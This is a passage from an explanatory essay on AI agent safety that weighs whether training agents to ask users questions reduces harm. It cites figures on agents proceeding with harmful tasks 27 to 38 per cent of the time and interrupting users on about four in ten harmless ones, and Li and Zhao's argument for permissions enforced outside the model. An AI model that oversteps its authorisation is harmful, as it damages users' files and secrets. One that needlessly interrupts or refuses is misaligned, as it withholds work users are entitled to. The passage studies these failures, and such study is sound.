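None of these measurements compares models trained to ask with models that weren't, so they don't show that such training reduces the harm. The *SEAM* figures suggest why reducing it this way may be difficult. If an agent that doesn't write out its reasoning asked a question whenever it would have answered "stop", it would interrupt its user on about four in ten harmless tasks and still go ahead without asking on 27 to 38 per cent of harmful ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* similarly argues that current systems in general lack a sense of when to be confident and when to be uncertain.

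In their position paper *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) go further and argue that no training can make an agent's actions safe. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which isn't in the text the model sees. They add that models trained to resist attacks learn surface patterns instead of intentions, and that this training makes agents fail at long tasks before any threat appears.

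Their evidence is about training models to refuse, though, not to ask. If the user's authorisation is missing from the text, asking the user can add it. Their argument shows that a model can't deduce permission from nothing, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to notice when permission is missing.

Li and Zhao propose giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and enforcing them outside the model. An agent that can't open the production credentials can't leak them, whatever it knows about the owner's wishes. But some tasks require the dangerous permission. A robot needs access to the room to move the box, and once it is inside, restricting access no longer protects the vase.
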